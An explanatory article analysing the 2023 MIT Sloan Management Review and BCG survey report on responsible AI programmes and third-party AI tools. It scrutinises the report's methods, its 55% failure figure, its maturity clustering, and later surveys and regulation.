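# The 2023 MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG report on responsible AI and third-party AI tools

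## What is the report, and how was the survey done?

*Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate*, by Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron and Steven Mills, is a management report on how large organisations handle the risks of artificial intelligence, especially AI from outside suppliers. "RAI" stands for responsible AI. MIT Sloan Management Review, the magazine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, published the report in June 2023 with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. It is based on a survey of 1,240 people at large organisations, and its best-known figure is that 55% of AI failures come from third-party tools.

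The author notes in Skillsoft's edition of the report list Kiron as an editorial director at MIT Sloan Management Review. They list Renieris as guest editor of the magazine's responsible AI series and a senior research associate at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Mills was a managing director and partner at BCG and its chief AI ethics officer.

BCG also sponsored the research. Sayed (2022) introduced the previous year's report on the magazine's Middle East site in *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible*, and described the project as "in collaboration with and sponsored by Boston Consulting Group". One reader of the full 2023 report, in notes that share its title, *Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate*, described that edition as sponsored by BCG too and dismissed it as marketing. BCG advises companies on AI, so it had a commercial interest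 in the conclusion that companies should spend more on managing AI. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it makes it more important that outsiders can inspect the questions behind them, which they can do only in part.

The two publishers ran their first joint survey the year before, in 2022, with 1,093 executives in 22 industries and 96 countries (BCG, 2022). BCG's (2023) summary of the new findings refers to a "third consecutive year" of surveys, evidently counting one that BCG ran alone in 2021. BCG reports a further round, completed in 2025, with 1,221 respondents.

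### Spring 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. In early April, Korean media reported that Samsung employees had put confidential material into it. Gordon (2023) wrote in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* that one had uploaded source code while asking for help with a faulty database, and another had shared an entire meeting to get minutes written. Samsung banned such tools at the start of May and later described the ban as temporary.

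Renieris and colleagues open their report with the Samsung leak and write that the news prompted many companies, including JPMorgan and Verizon, to block chatbots. But JPMorgan and Verizon acted before the Samsung story appeared. The report's own footnote cites a newspaper article about JPMorgan dated 22 February, about six weeks earlier. According to press reports relayed by Estrada (2023) in *A major bank has banned ChatGPT*, the bank was applying its standard controls on third-party software, not reacting to a particular event. Verizon had told its staff in mid-February that ChatGPT was off limits on corporate systems, according to Fortune's *Apple, Goldman Sachs, and Samsung among growing list of companies banning employees* (2023). Fox Business's *JPMorgan restricts employees from using ChatGPT* also puts Verizon's move a week before JPMorgan's. The error doesn't affect the survey data.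 If anything, the true sequence suits the report's theme better, since JPMorgan was treating a chatbot as outside software to vet.

The survey went out in the spring, or "early this year" in BCG's phrase. Most respondents could have heard of ChatGPT only a few months before, so much of the AI they had in mind was presumably older and more routine than a chatbot.

### What the terms mean

The report defines "responsible AI" as a framework of principles, policies, tools and processes meant to keep AI systems working for the good of individuals and society "while still achieving transformative business impact". Many ethicists would not include commercial return in a definition of responsibility. The 2022 survey used the same wording. A responsible AI programme is whatever an organisation sets up to put the framework into practice, such as rules, oversight committees, monitoring and staff training.

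*Third-party AI tools pose increasing risks for organizations*, Brown's summary for MIT's business school, defines a third-party AI tool as one that another company designed and that an organisation "buys, licenses, or accesses". The report also counts commercial APIs (interfaces through which a firm's own software uses a vendor's model), pretrained models, and data. The category therefore covers both a finished fraud-detection service that a bank rents and a downloaded model that its engineers build on. Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as third-party, although Nitzan Mekel-Bobrov, then eBay's chief AI officer, said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI at Risk* that it is often "difficult to disentangle the internal components from the external ones".

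Shadow AI is AI used in an organisation without its managers' knowledge. BCG defines it slightly more narrowly, as unauthorised development and use of AI. Fortune mentions an employee of the defence company Northrop Grumman who had used ChatGPT for coding problems for months before the company blocked it. If no manager knew, that was shadow AI. A survey of managers is a poor way to measure shadow AI, because they would not know about it.

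"AI failure" is the most loosely defined of the terms and the one that matters most. BCG describes failures as "ethical or technical lapses" that can get a company into trouble with regulators, the press or others. The 2022 report, *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2022), described failures ranging from systems that worked poorly to systems that exposed people or whole communities to harm. Both a sales forecast that was off by 10% and a hiring tool that discriminated against women could therefore count.

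The full survey questionnaire is not public. The magazine's method note gives the exact wording of three questions, but not the one about failures. That wording is also missing from the public opening of the report, the press release, and the summaries by BCG and Brown.

There is some sign that the answers depend on the wording. In the 2022 report, "nearly a quarter" of respondents said their organisation had experienced an AI failure. *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures*, part of MIT Sloan Management Review's series of expert articles that year, says 70% of survey respondents acknowledged at least one. Perhaps the two figures come from different questions or different subsets of respondents, but neither text explains the gap. Several experts in that article added that their answers depended on what one means by failure. Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University went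 furthest, holding that a system that fails ethically has not succeeded at all, though an engineer might well disagree.

### Who answered

According to the method note that MIT Sloan Management Review attached to its articles on the project, the researchers analysed 1,240 responses from people at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue, across 59 industries and 87 countries. Of these, 201 (16%) came from a localised version of the survey in China and 77 (6%) from a separate survey in Africa. The other countries supplied about a dozen respondents each on average, too few to reveal much about any one of them.

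The note does not explain how the team found its respondents, how many people declined, or whether the team weighted the answers to match the actual mix of large companies. A random sample of 1,240 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but readers cannot apply such a margin to this survey without knowing how respondents were selected. The survey's percentages describe the people who answered, and how well they represent large companies in general is a matter of judgement.

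One person answered for each organisation, so the figure in BCG's press release that 78% of organisations rely on third-party AI means that 78% of respondents said theirs did. This is good enough for some questions, since a manager can usually tell whether the company buys AI from vendors, whether a given law applies to it, or whether the chief executive takes part in discussions about AI. Self-report is much weaker on things the respondent may never have seen. A failure was recorded only if someone noticed it, the respondent heard about it, and the respondent considered it a failure. Its recorded cause is also the respondent's opinion. In a company with tens of thousands of staff, two managers from different departments could honestly give quite different answers.

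Survey respondents also tend to overrate their own organisations. In its 2021 survey of 1,034 large organisations, BCG asked executives to rate their company's overall progress on responsible AI, and compared that rating with the same executives' answers to 21 detailed questions. About 55% of the organisations were less advanced than their executives believed. Among those who said that their programme was fully in place, 54% had overestimated it. The detailed answers were also self-reported, so the comparison only detects overrating when executives contradict themselves, and an outside audit might find more.

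The report's comparisons between groups of organisations have a further weakness, because the same person described both the programme and its results. Respondents who are proud of their company, or who run the programme, may describe both generously, which would make better programmes appear to go with better results even if programmes do nothing. Better-informed respondents may report both more checks and more failures simply because they know more.

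Alongside the survey, the team assembled a panel of 22 specialists from industry, policy and academia and polled them several times during the project, each time asking how far they agreed with a statement. Not everyone answered every time; 18 responded to the statement that responsible AI programmes effectively address the risks of third-party tools. Half of them agreed, but the magazine found that some were describing what organisations do and others what organisations should do. The report uses the panel for arguments and quotations, and the panel's votes are separate from the survey percentages.

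The method note and BCG's summary give different numbers of interviews. The note lists three, with "industry thought leaders", while the summary cites "two dozen interviews with senior leaders". BCG may have added the 22 panellists to the three interviewees, which would make 25, but it does not say so.

### How the researchers identified "Leaders"

Much of the report compares "RAI Leaders" with everyone else, the "Non-Leaders". A statistical procedure identified the Leaders by sorting the survey responses into groups.

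The procedure began with three questions. One was "What does your organization consider part of its responsible AI program?" Another was how far the organisation had implemented and adopted those things. The last was "Which of the following considerations do you personally regard as part of responsible AI?" Respondents answered the first and last by ticking options on a list. The team regrouped each list into six options, so that the organisational and personal perspectives would have equal weight, and then turned the answers into numbers. The method note doesn't name the options, but a BCG release for the Middle East, carried by Zawya, reports results for two sets of six that seem to be the same ones. The programme components in that release are principles, policies, governance, monitoring, tools and implementation, and change management. The personal considerations are transparency, social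 and environmental impact, accountability, fairness, safety and wellbeing, and data security and privacy.

The team then applied K-means clustering, a standard algorithm that divides data points into a chosen number of groups, K, so that each point sits close to the average of its own group. In an invented example, six firms each have two numbers. The first is how many of the six components the firm's programme includes, and the second is how many of the six considerations the respondent personally accepts.

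| Firm | Programme components | Personal considerations | Group after first round | Final group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Low | Low |
| B | 2 | 1 | Middle | Low |
| C | 3 | 3 | Middle | Middle |
| D | 4 | 3 | Middle | Middle |
| E | 5 | 5 | High | High |
| F | 6 | 6 | High | High |

Suppose the algorithm has to find three groups and starts with A, B and F as the centres. Every other firm joins the nearest centre, so C and D join B, and E joins F. The algorithm then moves each centre to the average of its members. The centre of B's group is now at 3 components and 2.3 considerations. B is closer to A than to that point, so it switches to A's group. The algorithm recalculates the averages and stops, because every firm is already in the group with the nearest centre. The top group, E and F, would be the Leaders.

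The real analysis also included the question about implementation, and it too produced three groups. The researchers had to choose that number themselves, and they checked it by exploring the data and plotting it with UMAP, a technique that reduces data with many variables to a readable plot. The method note calls the results "naturally occurring clusters", which slightly overstates the result, because K-means returns three groups whenever it is set to three, even if the data vary smoothly from worst to best. Leaders are the group that came out most mature in both scale (how widely the organisation applies its programme) and scope (how many elements and concerns the programme covers). They are therefore advanced relative to the other organisations in the same survey, not by a fixed standard, which complicates comparisons between years, such as the reported rise in Leaders from 16% to 29%.

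The survey questions also have weaknesses. The implementation question resembles the overall self-rating on which many executives in BCG's 2021 survey had overestimated their companies. The method note defines scope partly as the concerns that the programme covers, such as fairness, safety and environmental impact, but the only question on these concerns is about the respondent's personal views. A manager who thinks that fairness belongs to responsible AI therefore raises the organisation's apparent maturity, even if the organisation has never checked a system for fairness.

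In the example, firm E's respondent accepted five considerations. If a colleague who accepts only one had filled in the form instead, E would be 4.5 units from the centre of the top group and 2.5 from the centre of the middle one, so it would no longer be a Leader, although nothing at the firm had changed. The method note includes no version of the grouping without the personal question, so it is unknown how many of the survey's real Leaders are in that group because of their respondent's opinions.

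## Do third-party AI tools cause most AI failures?

Renieris and colleagues write that 55% of all AI-related failures "stem from third-party AI tools". This is the report's most quoted figure. It is based on respondents' own accounts and does not depend on who counts as a Leader. It doesn't show whether third-party AI fails more often than AI that companies build themselves, because more than half of the organisations used only third-party AI.

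The main findings on third-party AI are these:

- 78% of organisations use it in some way.
- 53% use nothing else, and have designed or developed no AI of their own.
- 55% of AI failures stem from third-party tools.
- One fifth of the organisations that use third-party tools do not evaluate their risks at all.

The percentages have different bases. The 78% and the 53% are shares of all organisations surveyed, while the 55% is a share of failures. The one fifth is a share of only the organisations that use third-party AI, so it equals about 16% of all those surveyed.

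### What the 55% counts

BCG writes in its own summary that third-party tools are "implicated in" 55% of failures, which is a weaker claim than "stem from". If a bank buys a credit-scoring model, feeds it out-of-date customer records, and turns down people it should have accepted, the model is implicated, but many engineers would blame the bank's data. And if respondents counted every failure in which a bought tool played some part, the other 45% is not the share that involved in-house AI, since in-house components may have played a part in many of the same failures.

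Cases like this are probably common. One panellist in MIT Sloan Management Review's article on third-party risk said that responsible AI programmes often overlook "integration risks", the problems that arise when a company connects an outside tool to its own systems. A respondent who had to attribute such a failure to one side could reasonably have chosen either.

It is also unclear how the researchers got from 1,240 questionnaires to a share of "all" failures. The method can greatly change the result. In a hypothetical example, firm A has had 100 failures, 10 of them from bought tools, and firm B has had two, both from bought tools. Pooling the failures gives bought tools a share of 12% (12 out of 102). Averaging the two firms' percentages (10% and 100%) gives 55%. Counting the firms with at least one failure from a bought tool gives 100%. Averaging seems the most likely method because a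 manager can more easily offer a rough percentage than an exact count, but this is a guess.

### The base rate

Assuming the 55% is accurate and means what it appears to mean, the natural comparison is with the share of failures that third-party tools would cause if they were no worse than other tools.

In the published figures, 53% of organisations use only bought tools, 25% (78 minus 53) use both bought and in-house tools, and 22% use no bought tools. As an illustration, imagined here are 100 organisations in these proportions, each with one failure, and the mixed group's failures are split evenly between bought and in-house tools.

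| Organisations that use | Number | Failures from bought tools | Failures from in-house tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bought tools | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| Both kinds | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| No bought tools | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | 65.5 | 34.5 |

Bought tools account for 65.5% of the failures, about ten points more than the survey found. The gap may be wider, because some or all of the 22% may use no AI. The public summaries don't make this clear. If none of the 22 use AI, they can't have AI failures, and the share from bought tools rises to 65.5 out of 78, or 84%.

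The 55% figure is lower than equal failure numbers would produce, so it doesn't support the idea that bought tools are more dangerous, but it doesn't show that they are safer either. The illustration assumes that every organisation has the same number of failures, which is probably false, since a company with its own AI engineers is likely to run more AI than one that rents a single chatbot. If organisations that build AI have 1.8 times as many failures as those that only buy it, and everything else in the table stays the same, the share from bought tools drops from 65.5% to 55%. This requires only a modest difference in how much AI companies use. Getting from 84% to 55% requires stronger assumptions, but is still possible. It happens if the mixed organisations have a little over three times as many failures as the others and only a quarter of the mixed organisations' failures come from bought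 tools.

Companies that build their own AI tools may also look harder for faults. The trade news site MedTech Dive reported on a study of hospitals' predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of getting worse. Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test them locally for accuracy and bias. If companies in other industries behave similarly, they will find more of the faults in what they build than in what they buy, and the survey will understate the share of failures that come from bought tools. The survey could also overstate that share, because blaming a vendor is more comfortable than blaming a colleague when a system goes wrong.

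### Which data would decide it

A buyer who wants to know whether vendors' tools are riskier than in-house ones needs a failure rate per tool. Suppose the organisations in the survey ran 1,000 AI tools and had 100 failures, 55 of them from bought tools. If 700 of the tools were bought, about 8% of bought tools failed, against 15% of in-house ones. If only 300 were bought, bought tools would still account for 55% of failures, but about 18% of them would have failed, against about 6% of in-house ones.

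The public material doesn't give the number of systems, but there is an official figure for UK finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that a third of AI use cases at financial firms were third-party implementations, up from 17% in 2022. If the same proportion held for the organisations in the 2023 report, third-party tools would have made up 33% of uses but caused 55% of failures, and each third-party use would have been about 2.4 times as likely to fail as an in-house one. This reverses the impression the table gave. Banks are better able than most companies to build their own software, so the figure may not apply to retailers or manufacturers, but it is a good reason not to treat the base-rate calculation as a defence of vendors.

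To determine whether third-party tools cause most AI failures, researchers would need to know how many bought, in-house and mixed systems each organisation has, how closely it checks each kind and, ideally, how heavily people use them. They would also need the number of failures for each kind, counted under one definition, with some record of severity. The most useful respondents would be the 25% whose organisations use both bought and in-house tools, roughly 310 people. Comparing the two for similar tasks inside the same company would control for many of the differences between companies. MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG may well have some of these data already.

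Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) did part of this in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, a survey of 1,000 companies with at least $500 million in revenue, run by Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture. They asked how many AI systems each company was using or developing, in bands from none to "21 or more", and whether it built its own models or used other companies'. They screened out companies that don't use AI, which avoids the ambiguity about the 22%. But the questionnaire doesn't record how many of a company's systems are bought or how many failures occur, so the missing rate can't be calculated from it either.

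### Seven checks against three

The survey also asked how organisations evaluate the third-party tools they use. Those that used seven different methods were more than twice as likely to uncover lapses as those that used three, 51% against 24%. BCG names these methods in its press release:

- contract language that obliges the vendor to follow responsible AI principles
- pre-certification and audits of vendors
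- internal reviews at the level of the individual product
- adherence to relevant regulatory requirements and industry standards

Brown also mentions evaluating the vendor's own responsible AI practices. In all, there are five to seven methods, depending on how one groups them.

According to BCG, 68% of companies perform three or fewer checks. BCG does not say whether that includes the fifth that perform none. If it does, about 48% perform one to three, and 32% perform four or more. BCG infers that "the true failure rate is likely much worse" than the survey found.

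The reasoning is that failures exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and more checks reveal more of them. If organisations with three checks have just as many failures as those with seven, at least 51% of them have had one too. Only 24% know about it, so more than half of the affected organisations are unaware. Most companies are in this position or a worse one, so the reported totals must be far too low.

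The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the two groups differ only in their checks, which is probably false. An organisation with a lot of AI has more reason to set up an elaborate evaluation process, and it also has more tools that can fail. Suppose that every tool has a 5% chance each year of an obvious failure that staff would notice without any formal check. A firm with five tools has a 23% chance of at least one such failure (1 − 0.95⁵), and a firm with 14 tools has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴). In this example, the number of tools alone produces almost exactly the gap in the survey, without the checks finding any failures.

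Causation could also run the other way, since a company that has just had an embarrassing failure is likely to add checks. Chance is a less likely explanation. The public material doesn't include the number of organisations that used exactly seven methods, and it may be small. But even if there were only 50, randomly sampled, a gap of 27 percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance. The lack of public figures for organisations with one, two, four, five or six methods is a bigger problem, because a steady rise from one to seven would be better evidence than two points on the scale.

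BCG is surely right that companies have more failures than they report, because nobody finds every fault, but the comparison can't establish that the situation is "much worse". The researchers could test that claim by comparing organisations with similar numbers of tools, or by following the same organisations as they add checks. If BCG is right, the 55% is probably too low as well. For example, if companies miss half of the failures in bought tools and none in their own, bought tools actually account for 71% of failures.

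A count of methods also treats very different methods as equal. A contract clause may help a buyer recover money after a failure, but it doesn't reveal faults by itself. An internal review could test a hiring tool on the company's own past applicants to see whether the tool rejects women more often than men. An audit before purchase might uncover a defect that stops the company from buying the product, and a respondent might report that success as a lapse. Reuel and colleagues addressed part of this problem by asking how far companies had got with each of seven measures for buying AI, including checks that the vendor obtained its training data legally. The answers ranged from "not applied" to a requirement for all relevant systems, which separates a measure that a company has used once from one that it always requires.

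Their survey also suggests why many buyers do so little. 88% of the companies thought that the developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build products on), not the organisations using them, were responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI. Lack of expertise is another likely reason. A member of the 2023 expert panel told MIT Sloan Management Review that many companies "simply do not conduct tailored assessments" of the AI they buy, and mentioned limited resources and missing policies as possible causes.

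### How the figures changed in retelling

The figure on evaluation was the most badly misreported. In September 2023, Love wrote in *MIT Sloan blames third-party AI tools for 55% of AI failures* that "only 20% of companies have evaluated the substantial risks they pose". But the survey found that a fifth of the organisations that use third-party tools do no evaluation, so about four fifths do at least some. The same sentence appeared in IT World Canada's *MIT Sloan blames third-party AI tools*. Love lists a ZDNET article among the sources, and the mistake may have been introduced at any stage of the reporting.

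Love also describes the 53% as a share of the organisations that use third-party tools, but it is a share of all organisations surveyed. This error understates how many depend entirely on outside AI, since 53% of the 78% that use third-party tools would be only 41% of the survey.

Some of the distortion came from BCG itself. Its press release describes the 78% as "highly reliant on third-party AI", but the survey finding was about use. Brown kept the word "use". A manufacturer with hundreds of its own models and one licensed transcription tool belongs in the 78%, even though it isn't highly reliant on outsiders. The 53% is the better measure of heavy reliance.

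On its shop page for the report by Renieris and colleagues, the magazine writes that "few are assessing and managing the risks". Most people will take this to mean that few do it at all, which contradicts the report. A generous reader could take it to mean that few do it thoroughly, which the 68% would support to some extent. The press release's version is the best one to cite, because it states the one fifth correctly and says what group it is a fraction of.

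### Newer figures from British finance

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey in the series that supplied the use-case figures above. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that third-party AI was in 53% of the systems that matter most to the firms. This figure matches the 53% in the 2023 report only by coincidence, since it is a share of important systems and the 2023 figure is a share of organisations. It also doesn't continue the series from 17% to a third, which covered all use cases. It does suggest that by 2026 many financial firms were using third-party AI in their most important systems.

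Few of the firms seem to check these third-party systems closely. Only 24% reported a deep understanding of them, and 81% relied mainly on safety assurances from the vendors, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Financial Times story. This supports the 2023 report's concern about evaluation better than the one-fifth figure does, because a firm that accepts its vendor's assurances can truthfully answer that it evaluates third-party risk even if it has tested nothing. The regulators, unlike BCG, also have no consulting services to sell. But only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and the answers were again self-reported.

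The firms also depend on a few suppliers, with three companies accounting for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships they reported. A single faulty vendor update could therefore affect many firms at once, which makes it harder to count failures by origin. A survey of organisations could count an update that broke systems at fifty banks as fifty third-party failures, while the same mistake in one bank's own software would count as one in-house failure.

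## Were responsible AI programmes maturing, and did regulation help?

Between 2022 and 2025 many more organisations set up responsible AI programmes, but the evidence that the programmes got better is weak. Organisations that said they were subject to regulation had more mature programmes than the rest. Regulation may have helped, but the survey can't rule out other explanations.

### From 16% to 29%

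The share of RAI Leaders, the top group in the researchers' statistical sorting, rose from 16% of respondents in 2022 to 29% in 2023. BCG called this encouraging, but added that average maturity had only "improved marginally". These can both be true if many firms made small gains that took them past the threshold for Leaders. In a group of 100 firms where Leaders need a score of 70 out of 100, 13 firms moving from 68 to 72 would raise the share of Leaders by 13 percentage points but the average score by only about half a point, if the other firms' scores stayed the same.

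Sampling chance doesn't explain the rise. For random samples of 1,093 and 1,240 people, the standard error of the difference (roughly, the typical gap due to luck) would be about 1.7 points, and the 13-point rise is more than seven times that. But the samples were not random, and Renieris and colleagues acknowledge in a note that different individuals answered each year. After the launch of ChatGPT, managers who already worked on AI risks may have been more willing to answer. A few months of AI news could also have changed respondents' personal views, which count towards the grouping, and so raised the scores of companies whose programmes had not changed.

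The regional mix may also have changed. Separate surveys in China and Africa supplied 278 of the respondents in 2023. It is unclear whether the 16% for 2022 included respondents from such surveys, since BCG gives a total of 1,093 for that year, while MIT Sloan Management Review's *Executives Are Coming to See RAI as More Than Just a Technology* uses a combined total of 1,202. The regional mix can't explain the whole rise, though. Even if the 2022 figure excluded those regions and everyone else stayed at 16% in 2023, 74% of the 278 would have to be Leaders for the total to reach 29%.

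A bigger problem is that the researchers probably formed new groups each year. The method note by MIT Sloan Management Review describes clustering the 2023 answers and doesn't mention reusing the 2022 groups. In K-means, the line between two groups lies halfway between their averages. If the middle group averages 50 and the top group 90, the line is at 70. If some firms in the middle group then get worse and its average drops to 40, the line moves to 65, and a firm that scored 67 in both years becomes a Leader. The researchers could easily check for this by sorting the 2023 answers with the 2022 averages. Until they do, the direction of the change is easier to trust than its size.

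An organisation could also be classed as a Leader without having implemented responsible AI across the whole company. In the Middle East results carried by Zawya, 25% of organisations were Leaders, but only 16% had implemented it company-wide. If both percentages have the same base, more than a third of the region's Leaders had not done so.

BCG's press release, *Emerging AI Risks Underscore Urgent Need for Responsible AI* (2023), has a gloomier headline, which continues "More than 70% of Organizations Are Struggling to Keep Up". This evidently refers to the 71% who were Non-Leaders. But the Non-Leaders include the whole middle group, and none of the three questions used to form the groups was about struggling. Counted the same way, 84% were struggling in 2022, so the 2023 figure is an improvement.

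### Did the rise continue?

BCG reports that 85% of respondents in the 2025 survey were implementing responsible AI, compared with 52% who had a programme in 2022, but that the share with "fully mature frameworks" rose only from 16% to 25%. Its article omits the 2023 figure for mature programmes, which was 29%.

The article also doesn't define "fully mature", and two figures from the 2022 survey could fit. One is the 16% who were Leaders. The other is the quarter of respondents who, according to Stackpole in *New report documents the business benefits of ‘responsible AI’*, said they had a fully mature programme.

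| Survey | Has or is implementing a programme | Leaders | Respondent reports a fully mature programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 52% | 16% | 25% |
| 2023 | Not in the public material | 29% | Not in the public material |
| 2025 | 85% | 25%, if BCG means this | 25%, if BCG means this |

BCG probably means Leaders, since its comparison starts at 16%. In that case the share rose to 29% and then fell to 25%, rather than rising slowly. If BCG means the respondents' own descriptions, there was no progress in three years. Neither reading supports the idea that the jump in 2023 started a lasting trend.

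The growth from 52% to 85% is hard to reconcile with the programmes' reported ages. BCG reports that nearly a third of the programmes were less than a year old in 2025, and another 40% were between one and three years old. That leaves about 28% older than three years, or 24% of all respondents (28% of 85%). But three years earlier, 52% had said they already had a programme. Some companies may have shut down a programme and started again after ChatGPT, or today's managers may not know about earlier efforts. More likely, the two surveys reached rather different companies or asked about different things. It is also easier for a company to say it is "implementing" a programme than to say it has one in place.

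Of the 52% of respondents who had a responsible AI programme in 2022, 79% described it as limited in scale and scope, according to BCG. Only 11% of all respondents (21% of 52%) therefore had a programme without such limits, fewer than the 16% who were Leaders.

### Policies came before practice

Reuel and colleagues surveyed companies in February and March 2024 and gave each company two scores out of 100. Their survey is a better base for future comparisons because they scored companies against a fixed standard.

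The first score, organisational maturity, covers areas such as governance, risk management, training and support from senior leaders. Each question offered five levels, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the score is the average. The second, operational maturity, covers what the company does to its AI systems, such as testing a model's accuracy for different groups of people. Respondents first picked the risks relevant to them. The survey listed measures against those risks, and the score is the percentage of these measures that the company required for all relevant systems.

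Nine percent of companies reached the highest level (87.5 points or more) on the organisational scale, but only 0.8% did on the operational scale, and no company reached it on both. The average operational score was in the mid-thirties, and 7% of companies scored zero. Accenture's *From compliance to confidence*, a business version of the same findings with four levels instead of five, puts 72% of companies in the top two levels on the organisational scale and about 7% on the operational scale.

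Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies have policies they do not carry out. This is probably right, but their scoring exaggerates the gap. A company that is still rolling out a risk management framework gets 75 points for it on the organisational scale, while one that is still rolling out a bias test gets none for it on the operational scale. A company halfway through introducing everything would therefore score high on the first scale and zero on the second.

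Accenture also reports large gains over two years. The share of companies with a fully working governance model rose from 31% to 76%, and the share with a fully working risk management framework rose from 48% to 69%. The companies reported this about themselves, and Accenture, like BCG, sells responsible AI services. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* also reports that less than 1% of organisations have fully put responsible AI into practice, but the Forum wrote it with Accenture, so it is not an independent check.

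Accenture found that 43% of companies that acquire AI models had robust purchasing measures, such as regulatory checks and third-party audits. This fits reasonably well with the 2023 report, in which most users of third-party tools did some evaluation but far fewer did a lot. The 43% figure is probably too high for companies in general, because the survey excluded smaller firms and executives who could not see how their company made decisions on responsible AI.

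Research that relies less on executives describes a similar pattern. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, two thirds of which used interviews. In the older studies, bias checks were often one worried employee's own initiative. The review found more dedicated jobs, written procedures and routine tests in studies since 2023. One of the studies, by Vaast, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, who saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. The group was small, but following the same people avoids the main weakness of comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

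More than 120 of the 161 studies also reported that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI work, and this was still true in recent studies. Practitioners described teams with too few people and too little time, and some feared that their work was turning into box-ticking. The review has less information on companies that only buy AI, because most of the research is about people who build it. Deng and colleagues list purchasing staff among the roles that researchers have neglected.

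Together, these sources make it likely that formal programmes spread and that some became more professional. There is much less evidence that AI systems were tested better, which is what would protect customers and job applicants.

### Were regulated organisations better?

In the 2023 survey, 51% of organisations reported that laws not written specifically for AI applied to their use of it. For instance, a law against discrimination in lending also covers a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. Many of the organisations reporting that such laws applied were in financial services, insurance, healthcare and the public sector. According to BCG, they "account for 13% more RAI Leaders" than the others.

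BCG doesn't say whether it means percentage points or per cent, and the regional release repeats the phrase without explanation. Since 29% of all respondents were Leaders, a difference in points would mean that about 35% of the regulated organisations were Leaders, against 22% of the others. A difference in per cent would mean about 31% and 27%. In random samples of this size, a gap of 13 points would be far too large to blame on chance, but a gap of three or four points could easily be luck.

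Regulated organisations also reported detecting fewer AI failures, 32% against 38%. In random samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time, so it is probably not just noise. The gap is harder to interpret, because the press release refers to failures that organisations detected, while BCG's summary says "fewer AI failures".

That is hard to reconcile with the report's treatment of third-party tools, where BCG took a higher detection rate as proof that checking works. By that logic, finding fewer failures can't simply be a sign of success. BCG also credits regulated industries with stronger risk management, which by its own reasoning should have helped them find more failures.

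The number of organisations that detect a failure depends on how many have one and how many of those notice it. Suppose that 80% of the regulated organisations with a failure notice it, but only half of the others do. Then 40% of the regulated organisations had a failure (32 divided by 0.8), against 76% of the others (38 divided by 0.5), which would suggest that regulation helps a great deal. If the detection rates are swapped, the figures are 64% and about 48%, which would suggest that regulation does harm. The survey results fit both cases equally well. Regulated companies may also use less AI because approval takes longer, or their managers may be more reluctant to admit to a failure that could be a breach of the law.

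Industry is another possible explanation. Banks and hospitals had risk departments and compliance staff long before they had AI, so they might have better programmes even if no law applied to the AI itself. BCG found higher maturity in heavily regulated industries, but Accenture found no significant differences between industries in 2024. If Accenture is right, industry matters less than expected. The 2023 researchers could test this explanation by comparing regulated and unregulated companies within the same industry.

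The answers may also reflect how much organisations know about the law. Almost every large company is subject to privacy, employment or consumer protection laws, which still apply when it uses AI. Many of the 49% who didn't report such laws were probably subject to them. A company with a good responsible AI programme is more likely to have a lawyer who has told its managers this. In that case, having a good programme makes a company more likely to report regulation, rather than regulation making the programme better.

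Reuel and colleagues link more exposure to regulation with lower maturity, which seems to contradict BCG, but they probably misread their own result. They asked whether companies expected to come under AI rules, and numbered the answers 1 for "already", 2 for within three years, 3 for within five years, 4 for no and 5 for unsure. In their analysis, each step up this scale goes with a maturity score about two points lower. Higher numbers mean less regulation, so the less regulated companies were less mature.

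They might have reversed the numbers first, but their published results imply an average answer of about 2.3. A simple reversal would make the average at least 2.5, because 77% of the companies were already under AI rules or expected to be within five years. If they didn't reverse the numbers, which is more likely, companies already under AI rules scored six or seven points higher than those that expected none. This supports BCG's claim that regulated organisations have more mature programmes, though again it doesn't show that regulation caused the difference.

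In interview studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, staff often point to legal risk when they ask for money and people, and even a law that isn't yet in force can help them. In a few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, however, companies formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the experts to do it. The reviewers warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator without changing its products. A survey that counts policies and governance structures would rate such a company as mature.

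### The laws that the report expected

Renieris and colleagues expected stricter rules soon. They pointed to laws in New York, Illinois and Maryland on using AI in hiring, and to two proposed EU laws, the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive, which they thought would make vendors liable for harm to consumers.

New York City began to enforce its hiring law in July 2023, a few weeks after the report came out. Employers there need an independent bias audit for automated hiring tools, including those they buy. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The main rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them. The Commission dropped the liability directive in early 2025 because it saw no prospect of an agreement. But a separate 2024 EU directive extends liability for defective products to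 software, so this part of the forecast was not entirely wrong.

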